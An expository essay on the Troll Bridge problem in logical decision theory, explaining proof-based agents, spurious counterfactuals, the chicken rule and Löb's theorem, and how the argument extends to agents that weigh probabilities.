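# Troll Bridge and counterfactuals about one's own logic

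## Agents that choose by proof, and why they defy their own predictions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions. Almost every version relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent took some action, whether or not it does. Counterfactuals are easy for a person choosing between two roads home, but much harder for a program that can read its own source code. Such a program may be able to work out which action it will take, and it must then work out what would follow from an action that its own code rules out. Troll Bridge is a decision problem about this difficulty, in which an agent proves that a safe bridge would blow up if it crossed, and so never crosses.

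The problem grew out of work on simpler cases, much of it by people in or around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the theory of artificial agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) observes that a deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. Every other action the agent considers is therefore one it will not take. A theory of choice needs some way to determine what would happen if the agent took those actions, and the two standard theories do this differently.

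Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by what the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. The agent conditions its probabilities on the sentence "the agent takes action a" and calculates the expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would bring about and ignores what it would merely be evidence for. The usual version works out what an action would bring about from a causal graph, by cutting the arrows leading into the action, setting the action by hand and following the effects forward. In the literature on agents that reason about their own code, "bring about" need not mean physical causation.

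Self-knowledge causes problems for both EDT and CDT. If an EDT agent is certain that it will not take an action, the action has probability 0, and the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0. A little randomness makes the fraction well defined but doesn't make it sensible. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditional on the better action, the agent is malfunctioning, so the better action can look worse. CDT avoids the division by zero, but only because someone has already drawn a graph with the action as a single node, and nobody has said how to draw that graph when the action is produced by many transistors.

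### Two programs that can read each other

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote on the forum LessWrong, tried to get the alternatives out of logic alone. He modelled the world as a program U and the agent as a program A. U takes no input. Somewhere in its code it calls A, and in the end it returns a number, the utility. A can read the source code of both programs, its own included. It looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form

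A = a → U = u

which is to say "if A outputs a, then U outputs u", for the various actions a and payoffs u. When the search ends, A takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. This is the proof-based agent. Older texts often call it UDT, for updateless decision theory, after a proposal by Wei Dai from which Slepnev's version descends.

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the agent will also take a second box, which always holds 1,000. In the program, the prediction is another call to A. One can prove from the code of U, without looking at the code of A, that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. The agent finds these proofs and takes one box.

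U has no input, so its output is a fixed number before anything runs, yet strangely the agent still determines that number. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, named *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) after this oddity.

A simpler design would replace every call to A with a constant, run U once for each action and compare the results. Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers this design in *UDT with Known Search Order* but goes beyond it because he wants to understand agents that can use deduction to recognise other copies of themselves. A world may contain a program with different code that provably returns the same answer as A, and nothing in U labels it as a copy. An agent that reasons about its own output can discover the connection. But it does this reasoning in a formal theory, where "→" is the implication of ordinary logic, which is false only when its left side is true and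 its right side is false. So if A does not output a, "A = a → U = u" is true for every u.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

The agent searches for its proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard formal theory of the natural numbers with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, and we can code strings as numbers, so PA can describe them too. The claim that a given number codes a PA proof of a given sentence is then a statement of arithmetic, which a computer can check. For any sentence φ, □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of φ", and ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. So □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥ means that it is consistent.

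If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. For example, PA proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it also proves □(2 + 2 = 4), because the proof can be checked within PA. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □φ → □□φ for every φ. Also, if PA proves □(φ → ψ), it proves □φ → □ψ.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove □φ → φ for every sentence φ. The best-known case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA does not prove ¬□⊥, a sentence equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. For any particular number, such as 7, PA can prove that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1, but it cannot prove that no number does.

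Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. For example, if PA proves that a sentence H is equivalent to its own provability, then PA trivially proves □H → H, and so it proves H. The theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps, although it seems to permit circular reasoning. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, which says that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that PA together with ¬φ is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, which also applies to the enlarged theory, it must be inconsistent. Since adding ¬φ to PA produces a contradiction, PA proves φ. A Löbian proof is one that reaches its conclusion in this way, by reasoning from what would follow if the conclusion were provable.

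PA is consistent, yet it has models in which □⊥ is true. A model of PA is any collection of objects that satisfies the axioms, and the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form only one of them. By Gödel's theorem, PA does not prove ¬□⊥, so adding □⊥ as an axiom leads to no contradiction, and every consistent theory of this kind has a model. In such a model, some object fits the arithmetical description of a proof of 0 = 1. This object comes after all the ordinary numbers and does not correspond to any finite list of steps. So □⊥ is true in the model even though no proof of a contradiction exists.

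Logicians distinguish consistency from soundness for this reason. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers. PA with □⊥ added is consistent but unsound. The difference matters for agents that act on what their theory proves.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. U returns 5 if A = 5 and 10 if A = 10. Obviously, the agent should take the ten.

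In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) have the agent spend a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)" with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten. Given a long enough search, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though one would expect no such proof to turn up.

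Let P be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", and suppose that P is provable. Then the agent will find a proof and take the five. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets 5, and the second half is true because A = 10 is false. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can prove all of this from the source code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves P, so the agent finds a proof and takes the five.

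Demski and Garrabrant admit to a small cheat. Their agent took the five if it found a proof and the ten by default, so the procedure treated the two actions differently. Benson-Tilsen studies a fairer agent, which looks for proofs about each action separately and compares the results. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs, checking whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and keeps the first one that passes. It then takes the action with the highest payoff. To keep the search from running forever, he gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can correctly tell, for any sentence, whether PA proves it.

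This agent can fail too. Here is the proof, with a star on the steps that need facts about the order of the search.

1. PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, straight from the code of U.
2. So PA proves □(A = 5 → U = 5).
3. (*) PA proves that the agent, looking for the payoff of the five, settles on 5.
4. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10), because the agent takes only one action.
5. PA proves □(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0), because refuting the left side of an implication is enough to prove the whole.
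6. (*) PA proves that if □(A = 5), then the agent, looking for the payoff of the ten, settles on 0.
7. PA proves □(A = 5) → A = 5, because 5 is more than 0.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A = 5.

PA is sound, so the agent does take the five.

Both starred steps assume that if a proof exists, the agent settles on what it proves, but a proof's existence alone does not guarantee this. Step 3 holds if 5 is the first payoff the agent tries for the five. Step 6 requires the agent to test 0 before 10, because PA also proves the true sentence A = 10 → U = 10. Benson-Tilsen notes that the starred steps cannot hold for every search order. If they did, one could swap the two bills throughout and prove A = 10 as well, which would make PA inconsistent. The danger therefore comes from the agent knowing the order in which it would find proofs if they existed.

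When the agent proves "A = 10 → U = 0" like this, the sentence is usually called a spurious counterfactual and its proof a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion, that taking the ten has a bad result, holds only because the agent does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the error is stable. More thought does not remove it, since the logic contains no mistake to find. Experience does not help either, because an agent that always takes the five never sees what the ten would have paid.

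Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first seeing the danger, describes in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) an agent that receives a proof from a helper program, checks it, and acts on it if it validly shows some action to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The helper looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields at most 5. If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the sentence true. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this means it is provable. The agent can still end up with 5 even though it checks every step of the proof. Slepnev concluded that valid mathematical arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions.

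This failure can happen without malice. In the plain five-and-ten problem, an agent that looks at short proofs first will do well, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, because the honest proofs about such a simple U are very short. But if a long and complicated calculation comes before the line that returns 10, the honest proof has to include that calculation and grows with it, while the spurious proof can leave out that branch of the program and stays about as short as before. Slepnev adds that if the complicated branch actually returns 0, the spurious proof leads the agent to the right action for the wrong reason.

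Proof length seems to be a poor test for spurious implications. One reader suggested to Slepnev that an implication is spurious if its shortest proof works by disproving its antecedent. Slepnev replied that others had already proposed this, and that he could defeat the test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. That seems right, and it is a serious objection, because two formal systems can prove exactly the same theorems but differ in which proofs are short, and what would happen if the agent took the ten should not depend on that difference.

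### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov's remedy leaves the proofs alone and changes what the agent does about them. Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent has an oracle for provability and follows three instructions:

1. If the theory proves A ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise find, for every action a, a payoff u such that the theory proves A = a → U = u.
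3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first instruction is called the chicken rule, after Slepnev's phrase "play chicken with the universe". In the comments on the post, Nesov recalled having had an explicit version since April of that year, worded "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He later gave his own account in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012).

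If an agent's theory is sound, it can follow the rule of taking any action it proves it will not take, because it will never find such a proof. Suppose PA proved A ≠ 10. The rule would make the agent take the ten, so PA would have proved something false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so PA does not prove A ≠ 10, and by the same argument it does not prove A ≠ 5. The rule therefore never applies, though it sounds perverse.

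This is enough to block spurious proofs. PA proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the code of U. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, then, since U cannot return both numbers, it would prove A ≠ 10, which it does not. So the only payoffs the agent can find are 5 for the five and 10 for the ten, and it takes the ten. Anyone who assumes that PA is sound can work out this choice, since it is a fact about two deterministic programs, but PA itself cannot prove it. Slepnev counted this as the point of the construction. The oracle prevents the formal system from proving which action the agent will take, and "optimal" gets a clear meaning relative to that system.

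Slepnev's 2010 agent already followed something like the rule implicitly. It considered all the theorems it found about each action, not just the first, and took the action with the highest proven payoff. If it had proved A ≠ 2, it could then have proved that action 2 yields any payoff at all, including one high enough to make it take action 2. Fallenstein's tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) describes a similar agent with an oracle, which collects every provable pair of action and payoff and picks the best. It also shows how to rewrite the agent and its world as formulas containing □, so that the agent's action can be calculated.

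Even after such an agent finds its two genuine theorems and sees that one action is better, it cannot conclude that it will not take the other. Readers of the 2010 post raised this question and found the answer. To draw that conclusion, the agent would have to know that no further theorem will upset the comparison. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so the agent would have to prove its own theory consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

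The weakness of the 2010 agent was its limit on proof length, which somebody had to choose because nothing in the world program determines it. Slepnev returned to this problem in *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) and combined the chicken rule with a preference for shorter proofs.

The first version of Slepnev's 2011 post claimed that playing chicken would make the theory inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound. Soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency, and consistency alone does not ensure that the agent chooses well. For example, PA with □⊥ as an extra axiom is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. Suppose an agent uses this theory, and its chicken rule checks the ten first and then the five. Because the theory proves that it is inconsistent, it also proves that it has a proof of A ≠ 10, that the rule therefore makes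 the agent take the ten, and hence that A ≠ 5. In fact, the theory is consistent and does not prove A ≠ 10, so the first check finds nothing. The second check finds the proof of A ≠ 5, and the rule makes the agent take the five regardless of the payoffs.

### Whether an agent can do without the rule

Benson-Tilsen asked what happens to agents that lack an explicit chicken rule and know the order of their own search. His result rests on three strong assumptions. The agent has a halting oracle. The payoff depends only on the action, not on how the agent came to choose it. And the world is transparent, meaning that PA can prove the actual payoff of each action.

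Under these assumptions, only the true payoff of each action and the payoff the agent tries first (its first guess) matter. PA always proves the true implication, so the agent either reaches the true payoff or stops earlier at a false one. If it stops earlier, PA has proved two different payoffs for the same action, and so has proved that the agent does not take it. PA therefore proves every payoff for that action, including the first guess, so the agent must have stopped at its first guess.

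One action dominates another if its true payoff and its first guess are both higher than the other's first guess. Benson-Tilsen's theorem is that the agent takes the one action that dominates every action with a higher true payoff and isn't dominated by any action with a lower one. In the derivation above, the first guesses were 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. The five's true payoff and first guess are both higher than 0, so the five dominates the ten and the agent takes the five.

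With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible payoffs, there are nine pairs of first guesses for the two bills. If ties go to the ten, the theorem implies that the agent takes the five for only two of these pairs, those in which the guess for the ten is 0 and the guess for the five is 5 or 10. But whether an order of search succeeds also depends on the actual payoffs. Guessing 0 first for both bills gets the agent the ten. If the payoffs are swapped, so that the bill that wins ties is worth 5 and the other is worth 10, the same order of search gets it 5.

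What search order works whatever the payoffs are? Benson-Tilsen's Corollary 4.6 answers that the agent must guess high. The first guess for every action must be the largest possible payoff, or a formal ∞ that exceeds every payoff. The argument takes the action with the lowest first guess and supposes that some possible payoff is higher than that guess. A rival action might have that payoff, and it would then dominate. The agent would never take the first action, however much it was worth. (The word "only" in the corollary does need some room at the top of the scale. With nothing but 0, 5 and 10 on offer, and ties going to the second action, guessing 10 for the first action and 5 for the second is also always safe.)

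Guessing ∞ is another form of the chicken rule. If PA proved that there were one or more actions the agent would not take, the agent would assign each of them an infinite payoff and take one of them, so PA would have proved a falsehood. This is why Benson-Tilsen titled the corollary "Playing chicken with the universe is the only way to win". The corollary holds for a narrow class of agents, and he presents it only as "some small evidence" that an agent with unlimited powers of deduction may have to cripple its self-knowledge.

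He disliked the conclusion. An agent that follows the rule seems to sabotage its self-knowledge on purpose. It might also delete the rule as a nuisance if it could edit its own code. And the rule does not carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, where the nearest equivalent may leave an action with a probability only infinitesimally above zero. He hoped instead for a theory of logical uncertainty, in which an agent need not already believe everything that follows from its beliefs.

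A lemma in the discussion under Slepnev's 2011 post shows another effect of the chicken rule. Let a be the first action that the rule checks. The code guarantees that if PA proves A ≠ a, the agent takes a, so PA proves □(A ≠ a) → A = a. Putting a box around both sides gives □□(A ≠ a) → □(A = a). Whatever is provable is provably provable, so □(A ≠ a) → □□(A ≠ a). Together, these give □(A ≠ a) → □(A = a). If PA proves both A ≠ a and A = a, it is inconsistent, so PA proves □(A ≠ a) → □⊥. The agent can therefore prove that if the chicken rule ever makes it take a, PA is inconsistent.

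Suppose the chicken rule checks the five first in the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes the ten, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't take the five, so there are models of PA in which it does. The ordinary comparison of payoffs never selects the five, so the code can only choose it through the chicken rule, and PA therefore proves A = 5 → □⊥. When this agent considers taking the five, it is considering a situation in which PA is inconsistent. The inconsistency doesn't change the payoff here, because U is 5 whenever the agent takes the five, but in Troll Bridge the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

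## The Troll Bridge argument, step by step

An agent comes to a stream with a bridge over it. The bridge is the better way to get where the agent is going, and wading through the stream is the worse one. A troll under the bridge will blow it up, with the agent on it, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the formal version, the dumb reason is that PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

- U = 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
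- U = −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- U = 0 if the agent stays off the bridge

PA is consistent, so this troll never blows up the bridge, and a program that crossed without any reasoning would get 10. The proof-based agent stays off the bridge and gets 0. It also proves that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed.

Abram Demski told the story in this form in *Troll Bridge* (2019). He credits all the results to Sam Eisenstat and thinks, but isn't sure, that the troll was the idea of "Tsvi", presumably Benson-Tilsen. The mathematics was four years old by then, but Eisenstat's post didn't include the troll, which made it hard to follow and find. Fallenstein had published a closely related problem slightly earlier. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, both problems were counterexamples to the "trolljecture", a conjecture from a MIRI workshop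 about using proof lengths to identify the right counterfactuals.

### Fallenstein's version

Fallenstein was studying the effect of the chicken rule described above. If the agent does not actually take an action, then in the models of PA where it does, it typically does so because of the rule. Yet the agent in effect judges the action by what U returns in those models. In Fallenstein's 2015 problem, U returns a low value in exactly those models.

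Action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays 0. (Fallenstein first ranked the outcomes without numbers and used these values later, in a comment.) The threat of getting 0 looks empty because PA is sound. If PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, then the agent does not take it, so any agent that does take action 1 gets 10.

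Fallenstein's agent goes through the payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it checks whether PA proves that action 1 leads to that payoff, then whether PA proves that action 2 does. It takes the action in the first proof it finds. It has no separate chicken rule and doesn't need one, because if PA proved A ≠ 1, it would also prove A = 1 → U = 10, and the agent would take action 1 at once.

Suppose that PA proves A = 1 → U = 0, and suppose that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves A = 2 → U = 5, so the search never gets past that sentence. The agent must therefore have found a proof of A = 1 → U = 10 or of A = 1 → U = 5. Either one, combined with A = 1 → U = 0, means that PA proves A ≠ 1. But this is the condition under which action 1 pays 0, so U = 0. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

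□(A = 1 → U = 0) → (A = 1 → U = 0)

and by Löb's theorem it proves A = 1 → U = 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. It cannot in fact take action 1, because then the theorem would make the payoff 0, and PA would have proved A ≠ 1 falsely.

One could reply that every agent does badly in some world. Fallenstein considered a world that runs a copy of a particular agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. That agent always gets punished there, but it had no better option and is right about the options it had, because if it had acted differently, the copy would have too. In Fallenstein's problem, unlike in that world, the agent seems to have had a better option and to have been wrong about it.

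The agent gets no warning of this. PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, which is what the chicken rule was supposed to ensure. By the standard of the last section, the agent is working properly and knows what each action leads to.

### Eisenstat's version

Eisenstat made the payoff depend directly on the consistency of PA. His post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015), has a very short world program and an even shorter agent:

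- U returns 10 if A = 1 and PA is consistent, 0 if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent, and 5 if A = 2.
- A returns 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10, and returns 2 otherwise.

The agent checks only whether it can show that action 1 yields 10. If it can't, it has nothing else to search for, because action 2 plainly yields 5.

When does this agent take action 1?

1. Suppose A = 1. By the code of A, PA proves A = 1 → U = 10.
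2. PA can verify that this proof exists, and it can verify from the code that the proof makes the agent take action 1. So PA proves A = 1.
3. Putting these together, PA proves U = 10.
4. By the code of U, the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent. So PA proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So □⊥.

PA can carry out all of these steps itself. Only step 5 might need justification, and PA can carry it out because it proves a version of Löb's theorem, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives □(¬□⊥) → □⊥. So PA proves A = 1 → □⊥.

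The converse is quick. If PA is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including A = 1 → U = 10, and the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves

A = 1 ↔ □⊥

which leaves two possibilities in the models of PA:

| Models of PA | "PA proves A = 1 → U = 10" | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ is false | false | 2 | 5 |
| □⊥ is true | true | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary natural numbers are a model of PA in which □⊥ is false, so the real agent takes action 2 and gets 5. There is no model of PA in which the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, so A = 1 → U = 0 is true in every model. Any sentence that is true in every model of PA is a theorem of PA, so PA proves A = 1 → U = 0.

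This theorem differs from the spurious one in the five-and-ten problem, where PA could prove that the agent did not take the ten. Here PA does not prove A ≠ 1, because the agent takes action 1 in the models where □⊥ is true. PA also does not prove A = 1 → U = 10, so the agent has only one answer about action 1 and no contradictory theorem that might cast doubt on it.

Fallenstein's problem is equivalent to this one for Fallenstein's agent. If PA proves A ≠ 1, it also proves A = 1 → U = 10, and it proves that this proof exists. The agent checks that sentence first, so PA also proves A = 1 and is inconsistent. "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1" is therefore equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", and the agent gets the same utility in both worlds.

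Eisenstat's own proof was different. He added the sentence "A = 1 and U ≠ 0" to PA as an axiom and showed that the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. He concluded by Gödel's second theorem that PA refutes the added sentence, and so proves A = 1 → U = 0. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that the second theorem applies to theories this strong because they can formalize the reasoning behind Gödel's first theorem, which the much weaker arithmetic Q cannot do.

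Eisenstat's argument also works for an agent without an oracle, whose search stops at proofs of length n. The length of the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 grows only like the logarithm of n, roughly the number of digits in n. PA also proves A = 1 → U = 10, because a proof can trace the agent's computation to the end, show that the agent takes action 2, and conclude that A = 1 is false, which makes the implication true. But any such proof must be longer than n, since the agent would have taken action 1 if it had found one. So however large n is, the agent can find a proof of A = 1 → U = 0 but not of A = 1 → U = 10.

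### Demski's version and the proof by Löb's theorem

Eisenstat's agent considers only one sentence, so one might expect a more thorough agent to do better. The agent in *Troll Bridge* compares everything it can prove about both actions, as do the agents that get the ten in the five-and-ten problem. Demski points out that Löbian proofs do not easily mislead this agent.

The proof needs two facts about its code:

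- The agent crosses only if PA proves cross → U = 10 or cross → U = 0. PA always proves that staying yields 0, so crossing has to do at least as well.
- If PA proves cross → U = 10, the agent crosses. No payoff is higher than 10, and this agent checks crossing before staying.

Now reason within PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves cross → U = −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Then PA also proves cross → U = 10 or cross → U = 0. U cannot have two values, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
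4. Since PA refutes the "if" part, it proves cross → U = 10. PA can verify that it has this proof, and that the proof makes the agent cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA has now proved that the agent crosses and that it does not. So □⊥.
6. The agent is on the bridge and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
7. Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses, we have cross → U = −10.
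8. Dropping the supposition in step 1 as well, we have □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves cross → U = −10. It also proves that staying yields 0. If PA also proved a better outcome for crossing, it would be inconsistent by steps 3 to 5. PA is consistent, so the agent stays off the bridge.

The table for Eisenstat's problem also applies here, with different payoffs. Crossing yields −10 only if □⊥ is true, so PA proves cross → □⊥, and this agent would cross if PA were inconsistent. The agent crosses and gets −10 in the models where □⊥ is true, and stays and gets 0 in the others.

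This proof differs from the one in Demski's post in two places. Demski goes straight from the two conflicting implications to the inconsistency of PA, "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10". But "cross → U = 10" and "cross → U = −10" conflict only if the agent crosses, so together they show only that PA proves the agent does not cross. One reader got stuck on this and then worked out the missing steps in the comments, much as in step 4. Another argued by contradiction that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove in advance that the agent does not cross, yet the two implications would give such a proof.

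The other difference is the order of the suppositions. Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then supposes that there is a proof that crossing is bad, and applies Löb's theorem while the first supposition is still in force. Stuart Armstrong, who discussed the post with him in the comments, objected that this is not a valid use of the theorem. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □B → B without further assumptions. If PA proves it only under an assumption A, so that PA proves A → (□B → B), it does not follow that PA proves A → B.

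Armstrong's counterexample takes □B → B as the assumption A. PA trivially proves A → (□B → B), so the faulty rule would give (□B → B) → B for every B. If B is ⊥, then □B → B is the statement that PA is consistent, so under the faulty rule PA would prove that its own consistency implies a contradiction, and therefore that it is inconsistent. Armstrong added that the rule would be valid if □B meant provability in PA with A as an extra axiom, and asked whether the flaw could be fixed.

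We can fix this by supposing the proof first and the crossing second, then dropping both suppositions before using Löb's theorem. This works because the sentence to which the theorem applies, cross → U = −10, already includes the crossing as its "if" part. Nothing else in the argument has to change.

### Certainty about the explosion

Demski doesn't object to the agent staying put. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which the agent cannot prove, so one would expect it to find no theorem about crossing and settle for the sure 0. That would perhaps be overcautious, but understandable.

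The agent has a proof that the bridge would explode, but Demski thinks it should arguably be uncertain about this. Eisenstat had already made the same point about his own version. If action 1 were taken, he would expect PA to remain consistent and the payoff to be 10. Someone less sure might divide their probability between 10 and 0, but it is surprising that an account of counterfactuals would be certain of 0, the less intuitive answer.

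The agent also reasons as though it could control whether PA is consistent. According to its theorems, PA is inconsistent if it crosses and consistent if it stays. Yet whether some string of symbols is a proof of 0 = 1 was settled before anyone built a bridge or an agent. (Several people deny that the agent makes any mistake here.)

Armstrong doubted that one could speak of the agent's counterfactual reasoning. He argued that Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists but reveals little about what the proof looks like, so we don't know which counterfactuals it involves. Demski replied that he meant only that the agent uses provable consequences as its counterfactuals, whatever the proofs look like inside.

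Eisenstat traced the trouble to one step of his proof, the inference from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded". He called this step "causally backwards". The search causes the action, but the step infers the search's success from the action. The inference is logically valid, but it is not how people ordinarily work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Causal decision theory rules out such backward steps by cutting the arrows that lead into the action, but Eisenstat said nobody had a good counterpart of this cut for logic. Step 3 of the proof by Löb's theorem contains the same backward inference, from the crossing to the conclusion that PA must have proved something good about crossing.

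### How much depends on the agent's code

Armstrong also objected that the argument depends heavily on the agent's last line, which determines what it does when its search finds nothing. Demski's agent stays by default. If it crossed by default, it could be on the bridge without PA having proved anything good about crossing, and the inference from crossing to such a proof would fail.

Demski gave two replies. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only under some default actions, someone has to know in advance which default to give it, and he saw no way to do that. Second, he proposed changing the troll to fit the agent. The new troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches its last line, since crossing by default is also a dumb reason to cross. One could no longer accuse the agent of reasoning as if it controlled PA, but the agent would still treat the explosion as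 a definite consequence of crossing, on circular grounds. Demski said he had not checked the proof for this variant in detail.

Whether the variant works depends on the rest of the code. If the agent looks only for proofs that crossing yields 10 or 0, and crosses when it finds none, then it always crosses. The new troll does blow up the bridge, so a proof that the bridge will explode is correct. If the agent also looks for proofs about staying, it always finds the proof that staying yields 0, so the last line, which makes it cross when it finds no proof, makes no difference.

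Armstrong had suggested that an agent of this more thorough kind, which runs through all the possible payoffs and actions, could escape the argument. Demski replied that essentially the same proof still works, and Armstrong agreed. But the order in which the agent checks its actions matters, and Armstrong had not specified it.

Suppose the agent checks whether PA proves stay → U = 10 before it checks cross → U = 10. If PA is inconsistent, it proves stay → U = 10, so the agent stays. PA can prove this from the code, so it also proves that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent and U = 10. In reality the first check fails, because PA could prove stay → U = 10 only by proving that the agent crosses, and the agent stays in some models of PA. The agent then finds the proof of cross → U = 10, crosses the bridge and gets 10.

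Demski tried to cover this order as well in his reply. The argument fails where it infers "PA proves it" from "PA proves that a proof exists", an inference that PA cannot make in general.

The original troll therefore catches only agents that would cross if PA were inconsistent. Catching an agent that checks staying first requires putting the troll in the stream and giving wading the better payoff. Swapping the names of the two actions in the original proof then gives a proof that wading ends in disaster, so this agent will not wade.

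## The same argument for agents that weigh probabilities

The proof-based agent's refusal to cross is understandable, since it can't prove that the bridge is safe. An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. It can't be certain that its logic is consistent either, but it can judge that its logic is probably consistent and take the risk of crossing.

Let p be the probability that the bridge blows up. The expected utility of crossing is 10 × (1 − p) − 10 × p, or 10 − 20p. Staying has a utility of 0, so crossing is better if p is below one half. If the explosion had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, crossing would be better unless the agent were more than 99.99999% sure of an explosion.

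In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that an agent that weighs probabilities still stays off the bridge. He considers this worse than the proof-based agent's failure, because an agent that can weigh risks has no excuse for refusing such a good bet.

### Demski's agent and the proof

The agent has a probability distribution P over sentences, and P respects logic. This means that P gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever PA refutes, however long the proof. The agent follows three instructions in order:

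1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected utility, and stay if there is a tie.

The agent calculates expected utility as EDT does, by conditioning on each action. The first two instructions are a chicken rule for probabilities. They cover the cases in which conditioning would require dividing by 0.

If the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing, which is a dumb reason to cross, the troll blows up the bridge. If it crosses because it expects more utility from crossing than from not crossing, the bridge holds and the agent gets 10.

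The proof resembles the one for proof-based agents. Reason within PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves cross → U = −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. From the agent's code, either P(cross) = 0 or crossing has a higher expected utility than staying.
4. If P(cross) is not 0, the expected utility of crossing is −10, because PA refutes "the agent crosses and gets something other than −10" and P gives that sentence probability 0. The expected utility of staying is 0, so crossing does not have the higher expected utility.
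5. So P(cross) = 0, and this is why the agent crosses.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
7. Dropping the supposition that the agent crosses, we have cross → U = −10.
8. Dropping the supposition in step 1 as well, we have □(cross → U = −10) → (cross → U = −10).

By Löb's theorem, PA proves cross → U = −10.

PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof must also cover the case where PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves and refutes every sentence, but P cannot give a sentence both probability 1 and probability 0. Demski's definition avoids this conflict by requiring only that refuted sentences get probability 0. If PA were inconsistent, every probability would be 0, so P(cross) would be 0 and the agent would cross, as step 5 concludes.

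The real agent's expected utility for crossing is −10, so it can cross only if P(cross) = 0. If P gives 0 only to sentences that PA refutes, the soundness of PA rules out that case, as it did for the original chicken rule, so the agent stays.

The calculation at the start of this section went wrong because it treated p as a general doubt about the agent's logic. EDT uses the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses, which is 1. PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if P(cross) = 0, so the agent must give these two sentences the same probability. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that P(cross) = 0, it must give crossing the same chance, and the bridge blows up in every case where it crosses. More confidence in PA doesn't help, because it lowers both probabilities equally.

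The size of the loss doesn't matter either. The proof works as long as the explosion is no better than staying, because the agent stays when the two are tied. An agent that would lose only 0.000001, or nothing, still gives up the chance to gain 10.

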